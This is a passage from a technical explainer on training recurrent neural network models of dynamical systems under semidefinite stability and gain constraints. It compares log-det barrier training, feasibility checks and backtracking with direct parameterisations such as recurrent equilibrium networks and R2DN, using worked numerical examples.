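$$J = \|\tilde y - S(\tilde u)\|^2 - \alpha\sum_i \log\det M_i - \alpha\sum_j \log\lambda_j.$$

The first term is the simulation error on one batch of data, with recorded input $\tilde u$ and output $\tilde y$. The $M_i$ are the constraint matrices, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number.

The determinant of a matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, which are all positive if the matrix is positive definite. The smallest eigenvalue reaches zero at the edge of the feasible set, so the determinant does too, and $-\log\det M$ goes to infinity. Halving the determinant adds only $0.69\alpha$ to the objective, so with a small $\alpha$ the barrier has little effect until the model is close to the edge.

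The terms for the multipliers $\lambda_j$ push them further from zero, which makes the later division by $\Lambda$ safer. Feasibility doesn't require these terms, since $M \succ 0$ already makes the multipliers positive.

If the constraint only requires a finite gain, the objective has no minimum, because multiplying $E$, $F$, $P$, $\Lambda$, the biases and the matrices with tildes by the same factor $c$ multiplies $M$ by $c$ without changing the model. With ten states and ten neurons, $M$ is 30 by 30, so $c = 10$ lowers $-\alpha\log\det M$ by about $69\alpha$. For barrier objectives that are not bounded below, *Stochastic interior-point methods for smooth conic optimization with applications* (He and Deng, 2024) suggests adding a small multiple of the squared size of the parameters. A prescribed $\gamma$ normally removes the problem, because the $\gamma$ blocks of $M$ stay fixed when the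 other blocks grow.

### Why the gradient points away from the edge

Let $\theta_k$ be one of the unknowns, and let $N_k$ be the matrix of derivatives of $M$ with respect to it. If $\theta_k$ changes by a small $\varepsilon$, then

$$\log\det(M + \varepsilon N_k) = \log\det M + \log\det\!\left(I + \varepsilon M^{-1/2}N_kM^{-1/2}\right).$$

The last determinant is a product of factors $1 + \varepsilon\nu_i$, where the $\nu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M^{-1/2}N_kM^{-1/2}$. Its logarithm is approximately $\varepsilon$ times their sum, which equals the trace of $M^{-1}N_k$. The derivative of the barrier is therefore

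$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_k}\left(-\alpha\log\det M\right) = -\alpha\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(M^{-1}N_k\right) = -\alpha\sum_i \frac{z_i^\top N_k z_i}{\mu_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$ and $z_i$ the corresponding eigenvectors of length 1. The numerator $z_i^\top N_k z_i$ is the rate at which $\mu_i$ grows with $\theta_k$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the barrier pushes each unknown in the direction that raises the eigenvalues. Because of the division by $\mu_i$, the smallest eigenvalue dominates near the edge. When it falls from 0.1 to 0.001, its push becomes a hundred times stronger.

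$M$ depends on the weights, $P$, and $\Lambda$, but not on the data, so the barrier's part of the gradient is exact even when a small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the rest.

### A training run

1. **Find a feasible start**, that is, values of all unknowns for which $M \succ 0$.
2. **Compute the gradient.** Simulate the model on a batch, differentiate the simulation error through all time steps, and add the gradient of the barrier.
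3. **Propose a step.** The usual choice is Adam, a form of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and rescales each unknown's step by the typical size of its recent gradients.
4. **Check feasibility** at the proposed point.
5. **Backtrack if the check fails.** Shorten the step, for example by half, and check again until the new point is feasible.
6. **Reduce $\alpha$** from time to time, so that the model can move closer to the edge if the data favour it.
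7. **Check the stored weights** after the last step, together with their own $P$ and $\Lambda$.

The last point matters when training keeps the weights with the lowest error on held-out validation data. These weights may come from an earlier pass through the training data (an earlier epoch), and the final $P$ and $\Lambda$ may not certify them.

To initialize training, Frank and colleagues solve a semidefinite program with a trivial objective, which returns a feasible point that does not depend on the data. A recurrent model can also start without a solver. With $E = P = \Lambda = I$ and all other matrices zero, $M$ is block diagonal with the blocks $I$, $2I$, $\gamma I$, $I$ and $\gamma I$. Small random weights can then be added, and $M$ stays positive definite as long as the matrix they add to it has norm below both 1 and $\gamma$. This model starts with almost no memory. Setting $F = 0.9I$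 gives it a slowly fading state, but the input and output weights must then be small enough for the prescribed gain.

### One weight and its barrier

Take the neuron from the fixed-weight proof with an unknown recurrent weight,

$$x_{t+1} = \tanh(ax_t + u_t), \qquad y_t = x_t,$$

prescribe $\gamma = 4$, and hold $P = \lambda = 1$ so that $a$ is the only unknown. The fixed-weight inequality then requires

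$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & -a & 0\\ -a & 1 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 4 \end{bmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad \det M = 2.25 - 4a^2.$$

This holds exactly when $a$ lies between −0.75 and 0.75. The larger matrix used in training has four times this determinant, which only adds a constant to the barrier. Fixing $P$ and $\lambda$ does not make the condition more conservative here, because for positive $a$ the true gain is $1/(1-a)$, which reaches 4 at $a = 0.75$.

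Suppose the data favour $a = 0.9$, a model with a gain of 10, and let $(a - 0.9)^2$ stand in for the simulation error. The objective is

$$J(a) = (a - 0.9)^2 - \alpha\log(2.25 - 4a^2),$$

and its derivative is

$$J'(a) = 2(a - 0.9) + \frac{8\alpha a}{2.25 - 4a^2}.$$

At $a = 0.72$ with $\alpha = 0.01$, the error contributes −0.36 to the derivative and the barrier 0.33, so the minimum is slightly further out, at about 0.722. As $\alpha$ falls, the minimum approaches 0.75:

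| $\alpha$ | Best $a$ | $\det M$ | Gain of the model | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.805 | 2.51 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.722 | 0.163 | 3.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.7467 | 0.0195 | 3.95 | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7497 | 0.0020 | 3.99 | 0.0022 |
| 0.0000001 | 0.7499997 | 0.000002 | 4.00 | 0.0000022 |

If the best weight lies well inside the set, the barrier makes little difference. With $(a - 0.3)^2$ as the error and $\alpha = 0.01$, the barrier moves the minimum from 0.3 to 0.294.

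When the loss is convex, as here, minimizing the loss plus the barrier gives a loss that exceeds the best feasible loss by at most $\alpha$ times the number of rows of $M$. But the simulation error of a recurrent network is not convex, so a tiny $\alpha$ does not ensure a good fit.

Training does not begin with a tiny $\alpha$ because gradient descent would then need very small steps. The last column of the table gives the step size above which plain gradient descent, started near the minimum, oscillates with growing swings. This limit falls almost in proportion to $\alpha$, because the barrier bends more sharply as $\alpha$ shrinks. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) argues that a sharp barrier is hard to minimise because its gradient changes so rapidly. It replaces the barrier with an extension that is also defined outside the feasible set and pushes violated constraints back. With such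 an extension the proof can stop holding during training, so only a check of the finished weights can establish it.

### Crossing the barrier

The barrier is infinitely high at $a = 0.75$, but gradient descent can step over it because it evaluates the objective only at the points it visits. For example, at $a = 0.7$ with $\alpha = 0.01$, the derivative is −0.207, so a step size of 0.5 moves $a$ to 0.803. The determinant there is −0.33, so its logarithm is undefined.

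Adam makes crossings more likely near the edge. It averages past gradients, so the weights keep moving outward for a while after the gradient has turned. It also divides each unknown's step by the size of recent gradients, so a very steep barrier does not produce a proportionally long step back. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about 0.001 per step, which is enough to leave the set from $a = 0.7495$.

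It is tempting to test feasibility by the sign of the determinant, which the objective needs anyway. A negative determinant does prove that the constraint fails. A positive one proves nothing, because two negative eigenvalues also have a positive product. In the example this cannot happen while $P = \lambda = 1$, but training changes $P$ and $\lambda$ as well. With $a = 2$, $P = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$, the matrix is

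$$\begin{bmatrix} -0.15 & -0.04 & 0\\ -0.04 & -0.06 & -0.02\\ 0 & -0.02 & 4 \end{bmatrix},$$

and its determinant is about 0.03. Yet this neuron has two stable rest states, near 0.957 and −0.957, and therefore no finite incremental gain. Both $P$ and $\lambda$ are positive, so the $\log\lambda$ term gives no warning. The barrier would now even work against a return, since an eigenvalue can change sign only by passing through zero, where $-\log\det M$ is infinite.

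The matrix $M$ is positive definite exactly when it has a Cholesky factorisation $M = LL^\top$, with $L$ lower triangular and positive on the diagonal. The algorithm tests this by computing the diagonal entries of $L$ one at a time, each as a square root, and it fails as soon as the number under the root is not positive. For $a = 0.72$ these numbers are 0.75, 0.309 and 0.762, so the factorisation succeeds. For $a = 0.8$ they are 0.75, 0.147 and −2.82, so it fails at the third entry. For the matrix with two negative eigenvalues, it fails at the first entry, where the number is −0.15.

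The same factorisation gives the determinant, which is the product of these numbers, and the inverse needed for the gradient. In *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022) therefore check feasibility with no extra computation.

### Three published procedures

Pauli and her co-authors train networks without recurrence, but under the same kind of constraint. The three procedures differ mainly in how they keep a step from leaving the feasible set.

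| | Revay and colleagues | Frank and colleagues | Pauli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | recurrent | recurrent | feedforward |
| Barrier weight | tenfold reductions down to $10^{-7}$ | starts at $10^{-3}$, tenfold reduction after 100 epochs | may decrease during training |
| Learning rate | starts at 0.001, cut to a quarter with each reduction of $\alpha$ | 0.0025 | small, decreasing further |
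| Infeasible step | backtracking line search | up to 100 backtracking steps, then training stops | step sizes chosen to avoid it |
| Feasibility test | strict feasibility in the line search | sign change of an eigenvalue | Cholesky factorisation |

Revay and colleagues lower both $\alpha$ and the learning rate after ten epochs without an improvement in validation error, and they end training when $\alpha$ reaches $10^{-7}$. In the one-weight example, the distance between the minimum and the edge falls roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. After four reductions, this distance is 10,000 times smaller, while the learning rate is only 256 times smaller. The steps are then about 39 times longer relative to the distance, so the line search has to shorten them more towards the end of training.

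Frank and colleagues write their constraint as $M \prec 0$ and use $\log\det(-M)$. They assume that the steps are small enough that a violation changes the sign of only one eigenvalue. This is reasonable because two eigenvalues rarely cross zero in the same short step, but a Cholesky factorisation of $-M$ at the end would remove the need for the assumption.

Pauli and colleagues start from small weights, because a network with small enough weights satisfies any positive Lipschitz bound. They take short steps instead of using a line search, which they consider too computationally demanding. In one version, they fix the multipliers before training, which keeps the constraint linear in the weights but makes it more restrictive. In the other, they train the multipliers too, so the matrix contains products of unknowns and the feasible set may not be convex. The barrier still works because it uses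 only the value of $M$ and its derivatives, whereas methods that repeatedly solve semidefinite programs require a linear constraint.

Engineers have since used a barrier to obtain guarantees that hold only in a region. Work from 2026 adds a barrier to the mean squared error so that, for a given set of inputs, the state of a recurrent model never leaves a bounded set. The linear matrix inequalities also limit the effect of the inputs on runs that start inside that set. The University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* describes a method of this kind for networks with the deadzone activation, which returns zero for small inputs. In numerical tests, the method identified systems that methods with a global stability constraint could not. The certificate does not cover runs that start outside the set or receive inputs that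 the analysis did not allow for.

### Stalling at the edge

Backtracking preserves the proof but can stop learning, because it shortens the whole step, including the harmless part that runs along the edge. Suppose the weights are 0.0001 from a flat edge and each proposed step goes 0.001 outward and 0.001 sideways. Backtracking halves the step four times to keep the weights inside, leaving a move of about 0.00006 in each direction. As long as the proposed direction stays the same, the weights can never move more than 0.0001 sideways in total. A larger $\alpha$ would have changed the gradient's direction before the weights got so close.

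The ship-motion experiments of Frank and colleagues seem to be an example of this. All sixteen constrained runs stopped early, after 336 to 758 of the planned 2,000 epochs, while all the unconstrained runs finished. Each constrained run stopped within 58 epochs after a multiple of 100, and nine stopped between epochs 503 and 526. If the tenfold reduction of the barrier weight recurs every 100 epochs, the runs tended to fail soon after the barrier weakened, with the learning rate unchanged.

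The validation errors support the same conclusion. The looser constraint, $\gamma^2 = 40$, should permit at least as good a fit as $\gamma^2 = 20$, but its best validation error was 0.106, compared with 0.092 for the tighter one. Overfitting is unlikely to be the cause, because unconstrained networks of the same form reached 0.045. Frank and colleagues suggest that training stopped at a poor local minimum near the edge of the feasible region, and that a better starting point than the arbitrary one from their semidefinite program might help. Their accuracy figures therefore reflect the training procedure as well as the constraint.

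In exact arithmetic, backtracking from a point strictly inside the set eventually succeeds. Halving the step a hundred times shortens it by a factor of about $10^{30}$, while reducing it by a tenth each time shortens it by a factor of only about 38,000. If the search still fails after a hundred reductions, either the reductions were too small or rounding error is the cause.

### Noisy gradients and safe step lengths

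Training on small batches adds noise to the gradient of the simulation error. This noise averages out over many steps while the weights are far from the edge of the feasible region, but near the edge a single batch can push them across, because the random part of one step may be larger than the remaining distance. The theory of stochastic gradient descent offers little help here because it usually assumes gradients that are bounded or that change at a limited rate, and the barrier's gradient satisfies neither condition, as *Single-Loop Deterministic and Stochastic Interior-Point Algorithms for Nonlinearly Constrained Optimization* (2024) points out.

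Published methods address this problem by adapting the step length to the remaining slack in the constraints. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* (2019) describes a rule by Hinder and Ye that stops any step from using more than half of the remaining slack in any constraint. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts the step length using noisy measurements of the constraints and their gradients.

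For matrix constraints there is a neat criterion. If a step changes $M$ by $V$, the new matrix is positive definite whenever

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\!\left(M^{-1}VM^{-1}V\right)} < 1.$$

This follows from writing $M + V = M^{1/2}(I + Z)M^{1/2}$, where $Z = M^{-1/2}VM^{-1/2}$. The left-hand side of the criterion is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $Z$. If it is below 1, every eigenvalue of $Z$ is greater than −1, so $I + Z$ is positive definite, and so is $M + V$. In the one-weight example, the edge is at $a = 0.75$. The criterion allows $a$ to change by up to 0.53 from 0, almost exactly 0.05 from 0.7, and almost exactly 0.01 from 0.74, so close to the edge it allows nearly all of the remaining distance.

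He and Deng build an algorithm on this criterion. It rescales every step to a chosen length below 1 in this measure. Every point it visits is then strictly feasible no matter how wrong the gradient estimate is, so noise affects only the speed of learning and no backtracking is needed. With one data sample per step and an average over past gradients, the number of steps to reach a tolerance $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-4}$, the same rate as without constraints. *On exploration of an interior mirror descent flow* (2025) uses the same safe region, known as the Dikin ellipsoid, for a related family of algorithms.

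He and Deng tested their method on regression, multi-task learning and clustering, not on recurrent models. Applying it to a recurrent network's constraint matrix would also require preserving the matrix's zero blocks and the diagonal form of $\Lambda$, which means solving a linear system at every step. Keeping Adam and shortening any step whose length in this measure is 1 or more would take less computation. Calculating that length requires $M^{-1}$, which the gradient computation already provides.

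### Rounding

Reducing $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$ leaves very little room for numerical error. In the one-weight example, the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is then about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Deep-learning software computes in single precision by default, which rounds each number by up to 6 parts in 100 million, or up to $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ for the entry 4. A factorisation accumulates several such errors, so it can succeed on a slightly indefinite matrix or fail on a feasible one.

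Storing the weights adds another rounding error. In half precision, a common 16-bit format that saves memory, the weight 0.7499997 becomes exactly 0.75 and the determinant becomes zero. Inverting $E$ and $\Lambda$ to obtain the ordinary weights introduces further error.

The final check should therefore use the exact weights the deployed model will read, in double precision, with $E^\top P^{-1}E$ as the storage matrix. Factorising $M - \varepsilon I$ instead of $M$, with $\varepsilon$ larger than the possible rounding error, makes the result safe. If the check fails by a small amount, one can use a solver to find a new certificate for the stored weights, accept a slightly larger $\gamma$, or return to a checkpoint from an earlier value of $\alpha$.

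### Cost per step

With one input and one output, the constraint matrix for a prescribed gain grows from 32 rows for ten states and ten neurons to 3,002 for a thousand of each. The computation needed to factorise and invert this matrix grows with the cube of its size, while the computation needed to simulate one time step grows with the square of the number of states and neurons. Doubling both the states and the neurons therefore multiplies the simulation work by four and the barrier work by eight. Each round of backtracking adds another factorisation. The extra time is manageable for small networks. In the experiments of Revay and colleagues, an epoch with the barrier and line search took about twice as long as an LSTM epoch.

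Longer recordings do not enlarge $M$. An earlier interior-point method for stable nonlinear models bounded the simulation error through constraints that contained the data, so those constraints grew with the recording. Umenberger and Manchester (2018), in *Specialized Interior Point Algorithm for Stable Nonlinear System Identification*, had to exploit the problem's special structure to reduce the computation per step from cubic to linear in the length of the data.

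For feedforward networks, Pauli and colleagues also reduce the cubic computation time. Each layer receives signals only from the layer before it, so $M$ is block tridiagonal, meaning its nonzero blocks lie only on the diagonal and directly beside it. The Cholesky factorisation therefore splits into one small factorisation per layer. For ten layers of 100 neurons, this means factorising ten 100-by-100 matrices instead of one 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which takes about a hundredth of the computation. The gradient also needs only the blocks of $M^{-1}$ on or beside the diagonal, because the derivatives of $M$ are zero everywhere else.

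The matrix for a recurrent model does not have this form. Eight of the ten pairs of different blocks are generally nonzero, because the state feeds the neurons, the neurons feed the next state, and both feed the output. A recurrent network with thousands of neurons therefore needs nearly the full cubic amount of computation at every step, unless its weights have some sparse structure.

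## Can the constraint be satisfied without a barrier?

Training needs a barrier only because a gradient step can move the weights outside the feasible set. The recurrent equilibrium networks of Revay and colleagues avoid this with a direct parameterisation, a smooth map from unconstrained parameters to weights that always satisfy the constraint. An optimiser such as Adam can update these parameters freely, without feasibility checks or backtracking.

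### Neurons that feed each other

A recurrent equilibrium network has one weight matrix more than the earlier model. Through this matrix, $D_{11}$, the neurons receive each other's outputs within the same time step:

$$w_t = \phi(D_{11}w_t + C_1x_t + D_{12}u_t + b_v).$$

The extra matrix $D_{11}$ gives the model depth. A multilayer feedforward network is the special case where $D_{11}$ contains the weights from each layer to the next and zeros elsewhere.

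Since $w_t$ appears on both sides, this is an implicit layer: its output is the solution of an equation. Such an equation can have several solutions or none. For a single ReLU neuron with $w = \phi(2w + b)$, both $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ are solutions if $b = -1$, and there is no solution if $b = 1$. Revay and colleagues had shown in their earlier work on Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks that exactly one solution exists for every input if some diagonal $\Lambda$ with positive entries satisfies

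$$2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda \succ 0.$$

For one neuron this means $D_{11} < 1$. That there cannot be two solutions follows from the quadratic constraint on the neurons. Two solutions for the same input would differ by some $\Delta w$, with $\Delta v = D_{11}\Delta w$, and the constraint $2\Delta w^\top\Lambda(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0$ would become

$$-\Delta w^\top(2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top\Lambda)\Delta w \ge 0,$$

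which is possible only if $\Delta w = 0$.

Simple iteration can still fail to find the solution. The neuron $w = \phi(-5w + 1)$ has the unique solution $w = 1/6$, but starting from 0 and repeatedly substituting the latest value into the right-hand side gives 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Revay and colleagues use a more reliable iteration, the Peaceman–Rachford algorithm, at every time step, and they solve a second system of equations to obtain the gradient. The acyclic version of the network needs no iteration because $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal. Each neuron therefore depends only on those before it, and the outputs can be computed in order. Revay and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well in their experiments.

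### Reading the weights off a positive definite matrix

With $\tilde D_{11} = \Lambda D_{11}$, the contraction constraint in the convex unknowns becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} E + E^\top - P & -\tilde C_1^\top & F^\top\\ -\tilde C_1 & 2\Lambda - \tilde D_{11} - \tilde D_{11}^\top & \tilde B_1^\top\\ F & \tilde B_1 & P \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

Its middle block is the condition for a unique solution, so a network that satisfies the constraint has a well-defined implicit layer as well.

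The barrier method chooses the unknowns and then checks whether this matrix is positive definite. The direct parameterisation works in the opposite order: it builds a positive definite matrix first and obtains the unknowns from it. Let $X$ now be a free square matrix with $2n + q$ rows, where $n$ is the number of states and $q$ the number of neurons (the storage matrix, earlier called $X$, will be written $E^\top P^{-1}E$). For a small constant $\epsilon > 0$ set

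$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I = \begin{bmatrix} H_{11} & H_{21}^\top & H_{31}^\top\\ H_{21} & H_{22} & H_{32}^\top\\ H_{31} & H_{32} & H_{33} \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is positive definite for every $X$, because $z^\top Hz = |Xz|^2 + \epsilon|z|^2$. Equating its blocks with those of the constraint gives

$$F = H_{31}, \quad \tilde B_1 = H_{32}, \quad P = H_{33}, \quad \tilde C_1 = -H_{21}, \quad E = \tfrac12\left(H_{11} + P + Y_1 - Y_1^\top\right).$$

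The free matrix $Y_1$ supplies the part of $E$ that cancels in $E + E^\top$. The blocks of $H$ must have sizes $n$, $q$ and $n$. The paper lists them as $n$, $n$ and $q$, but then $H_{31}$ would have $q$ rows, and $F$ must have $n$.

The middle block determines $\Lambda$ and $\tilde D_{11}$. In the acyclic version, $\Lambda$ is half the diagonal of $H_{22}$, and $\tilde D_{11}$ is minus the part of $H_{22}$ below the diagonal. In the general version there are two more free variables, a vector $g$ and a matrix $Y_2$, with

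$$\Lambda = e^{\mathrm{diag}(g)}, \qquad \tilde D_{11} = \Lambda - \tfrac12\left(H_{22} + Y_2 - Y_2^\top\right).$$

All other weights and the biases are free because they don't affect contraction. Dividing by $E$ and $\Lambda$ gives the ordinary weights, as before.

Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro introduced the idea of replacing a positive semidefinite matrix with a product of factors, which they used to solve large semidefinite programs. In their method, the factors must generally still satisfy nonlinear equations, but no such equations remain here because every block of the constraint matrix contains its own unknown, which can take the value determined by $H$.

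The $\epsilon I$ term excludes no contracting network. Scaling all the unknowns together leaves the model unchanged, so the smallest eigenvalue of the constraint matrix can always be made larger than $\epsilon$. Subtracting $\epsilon I$ then leaves a positive definite matrix, which has a factor $X$.

### One state and one neuron

For $n = q = 1$, take

$$X = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 & 1\\ 0 & 1 & 2\\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad H \approx X^\top X = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & -2 & 2\\ -2 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 1 & 6 \end{bmatrix},$$

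with $\epsilon$ too small to matter in the arithmetic. The blocks are single numbers, so $F = 2$, $\tilde B_1 = 1$, $P = 6$, $\tilde C_1 = 2$ and $E = \tfrac12(4 + 6) = 5$. The acyclic version has $\Lambda = 1$ and $D_{11} = 0$. Without input and biases, the model is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.4x_t + 0.2\,\phi(2x_t).$$

Each step multiplies the difference between two runs by a factor between 0.4 and 0.8.

Now suppose that a gradient step is far too large and changes the top right entry of $X$ from 1 to 11. Then $F = 22$, $\tilde B_1 = -9$, $P = 126$ and $E = 65$, which gives $A \approx 0.338$ and $B_1 \approx -0.138$. The factor now lies between 0.06 and 0.34, so the model still contracts, although the step may have ruined its fit to the data.

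In the general version, the same $H$ with $\Lambda = 2$ gives $\tilde D_{11} = 1$, so $D_{11} = 0.5$ and $C_1 = 1$. The neuron then feeds half its output back to itself:

$$w_t = \phi(0.5w_t + x_t).$$

For ReLU the solution is $w_t = \phi(2x_t)$, so only the description of the network has changed. With tanh, the two networks differ because the feedback changes the shape of the neuron's response.

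### Prescribing the gain

The constraint matrix for a prescribed $\gamma$ has two more rows of blocks, which contain fixed zeros and the fixed entries $\gamma I$. It therefore cannot be set equal to an arbitrary $X^\top X + \epsilon I$. If $D_{22}$, the direct linear path from input to output, is zero, the Schur complement removes the extra rows. The remaining condition is that the smaller matrix used for contraction must exceed

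$$\frac1\gamma\left(G_{\mathrm{in}}G_{\mathrm{in}}^\top + G_{\mathrm{out}}G_{\mathrm{out}}^\top\right), \qquad G_{\mathrm{in}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0\\ -\tilde D_{12}\\ \tilde B_2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad G_{\mathrm{out}} = \begin{bmatrix} C_2^\top\\ D_{21}^\top\\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

So we choose the input and output weights in $G_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $G_{\mathrm{out}}$ freely, add this term to $X^\top X + \epsilon I$, and compute the other weights from the sum as before. Large input or output weights enlarge $H$, which in turn enlarges $E$ and $\Lambda$. Dividing by $E$ and $\Lambda$ later makes the ordinary weights smaller.

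In the example, let $\tilde B_2 = 4$, $C_2 = 2$ and $\tilde D_{12} = D_{21} = 0$. Without the added term, the model is

$$x_{t+1} = 0.4x_t + 0.2\,\phi(2x_t) + 0.8u_t, \qquad y_t = 2x_t,$$

and its gain is 8. For $\gamma = 2$ the term adds 2 to $H_{11}$ and 8 to $H_{33}$, so $E$ rises from 5 to 10 and the model becomes

$$x_{t+1} = 0.2x_t + 0.1\,\phi(2x_t) + 0.4u_t, \qquad y_t = 2x_t.$$

The model's gain is 1.33. The slack between this and 2 comes from $X^\top X$, and training can use it up if a more sensitive model fits the data better.

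A nonzero $D_{22}$ must itself have norm below $\gamma$. Revay and colleagues ensure this with the Cayley transform, which for equal numbers of inputs and outputs reads

$$M = X_3^\top X_3 + Y_3 - Y_3^\top + \epsilon I, \qquad D_{22} = \gamma(I - M)(I + M)^{-1}.$$

For a single input and output, $M$ is a positive number, so $(1 - M)/(1 + M)$ lies between −1 and 1. The matrix added to $H$ then contains further terms in $D_{22}$. The same procedure handles other incremental integral quadratic constraints. Incremental passivity requires a nonzero direct path $D_{22}$, and $D_{22} = \nu I + M$ works.

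### Training without walls

Since every choice of the free variables gives a valid network, training can start from random values, without a solver to find a feasible point. This also makes it easy to sample random contracting networks, which is needed to build echo state networks. Revay and colleagues sampled one with 50 states and 500 neurons for a control problem and optimised only its output weights, which made the optimisation convex.

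Avoiding the barrier doesn't improve how the computation scales, because forming $X^\top X$ takes work that grows with the cube of $2n + q$, as does factorising the barrier's matrix. It still saves some computation, since the product is needed only once per gradient step, without the extra factorisations of backtracking, and graphics processors compute such products very efficiently.

The map also changes the loss surface. $X$ and $-X$ give the same $H$ and therefore the same model, but their average, the zero matrix, gives a model with no recurrent weights. A loss that was convex in the original unknowns would therefore not be convex in $X$. Zero is also a bad starting point because $H$ depends on the square of $X$, so the gradient with respect to $X$ vanishes there for any data. The map also introduces many redundant parameters. An acyclic network with ten states and ten neurons has 345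 weights in $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$ and $D_{11}$, but $X$ and $Y_1$ have 1,000 entries.

Near the edge of the feasible set, the surface becomes flat where the barrier would be steep. For a linear model with one state, let $X$ have a single nonzero row $(s, s)$. Then

$$a = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \epsilon}$$

is the factor by which the state decays at each step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $s = 1$ gives $a \approx 0.99$, and reaching 0.9999 requires $s = 10$. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable for any $X$, because $\epsilon$ keeps the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ away from zero. A model with very long memory may therefore take many gradient steps to learn unless $\epsilon$ is tiny, and a tiny $\epsilon$ leaves less protection against rounding.

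### R2DN: replacing the implicit layer

The implicit layer makes the network slow to run. In an acyclic network with 150 neurons, each time step involves 150 calculations that must wait for one another, which suits graphics processors badly. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the layer by setting $D_{11} = 0$. To recover the lost depth, they replace the row of activation functions with a whole feedforward network:

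$$w_t = \phi_g(v_t), \qquad |\phi_g(v) - \phi_g(\tilde v)| \le |v - \tilde v|.$$

The second condition is that $\phi_g$ has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Direct parameterisations exist for many such networks, including convolutional and residual ones, so only the linear part still needs a construction.

The proof is the small-gain argument. If the linear part maps every difference in $w$ to a smaller difference in $v$, and $\phi_g$ does not enlarge that difference, then a disturbance shrinks as it goes around the loop. The inequality $|\Delta v_t|^2 - |\Delta w_t|^2 \ge 0$ replaces the neurons' weighted constraints in the earlier balance of stored differences.

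For contraction, Barbara and colleagues choose $C_1$ and $\tilde B_1$ freely and set

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I + \begin{bmatrix} C_1^\top C_1 & 0\\ 0 & \tilde B_1\tilde B_1^\top \end{bmatrix},$$

where $X$ has only $2n$ rows. Then $P = H_{22}$, $A = E^{-1}H_{21}$, $B_1 = E^{-1}\tilde B_1$ and $E = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22} + Y - Y^\top)$ with $Y$ free. For one state, let $X$ have the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and take $C_1 = 2$ and $\tilde B_1 = 1$. Up to $\epsilon$, this gives $H_{11} = 5$, $H_{21} = 1$, $H_{22} = 3$ and $E = 4$, so the model is

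$$x_{t+1} = 0.25x_t + 0.25\,\phi_g(2x_t).$$

The slopes of $\phi_g$ lie between −1 and 1, so each step multiplies a difference by a factor between −0.25 and 0.75.

The size of $X$ no longer depends on the number of neurons. With 75 states and 150 neurons, $X$ has 22,500 entries, compared with 90,000 in the equilibrium network. The neurons also need fewer weights, because each neuron in a layered network receives signals only from the previous layer. For the same number of weights, a network with $L$ layers can have about $\sqrt L$ times as many neurons as an implicit layer. $\phi_g$ can also have almost any architecture, even a transformer-like one that no implicit layer can represent. An equilibrium network can in principle include convolutions, but its $D_{11}$ would need zeros in prescribed places, and there is no obvious way to choose $X$ so that $X^\top X$ has them.

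In return, the proof uses less information about the nonlinear part. It has no separate multiplier for each neuron, and it allows slopes down to −1 even if every activation function is non-decreasing. The earlier model $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - \phi(1.2x_t)$, for instance, has no proof of contraction on these terms. With ReLU, however, $\phi(v) = \tfrac12(v + |v|)$, so the same model is

$$x_{t+1} = -0.1x_t - 0.5\,|1.2x_t|.$$

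The absolute value has slopes of −1 and 1, and a two-neuron network can compute it. The small-gain argument works for this form because the linear part returns at most two thirds of any difference. Barbara and colleagues argue similarly, and more generally, that training adjusts both parts together, so it can absorb rescalings that would otherwise require multipliers. This makes the condition less restrictive than it looks, but it does not show that every equilibrium network has an equivalent of this kind.

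The loss is more definite when $\gamma$ is prescribed, because the conditions on $D_{12}$, $D_{21}$ and $D_{22}$ then depend on one another. Barbara and colleagues give a direct parameterisation only for $D_{22} = 0$, with the norms of $D_{12}$ and $D_{21}$ below $\sqrt\gamma$. The input can still reach the output immediately through $\phi_g$, but they acknowledge that the restriction may reduce accuracy when $\gamma$ is small.

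### Shrinking a trained network

A direct parameterisation yields the storage matrix along with the weights. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) uses this matrix after training to reduce the number of states without losing the guarantee.

Let $\Pi = E^\top P^{-1}E$ be the storage matrix of the trained network. To replace its $n$ states by a smaller number $\hat n$, write $x = V\hat x$, where $V$ has $\hat n$ linearly independent columns. The next state of the full network will in general not have this form, so it has to be projected back. Shakib does so with

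$$W^\top = (V^\top\Pi V)^{-1}V^\top\Pi, \qquad \hat A = W^\top AV, \quad \hat B_i = W^\top B_i, \quad \hat C_i = C_iV.$$

This projection maps each state to the nearest available state, with distance measured by the storage function, so it cannot increase the distance between two states. Every inequality in the original proof therefore still holds, with the same $\gamma$, the same contraction rate and the storage matrix $V^\top\Pi V$. The argument works for any $V$ and doesn't require solving a semidefinite program.

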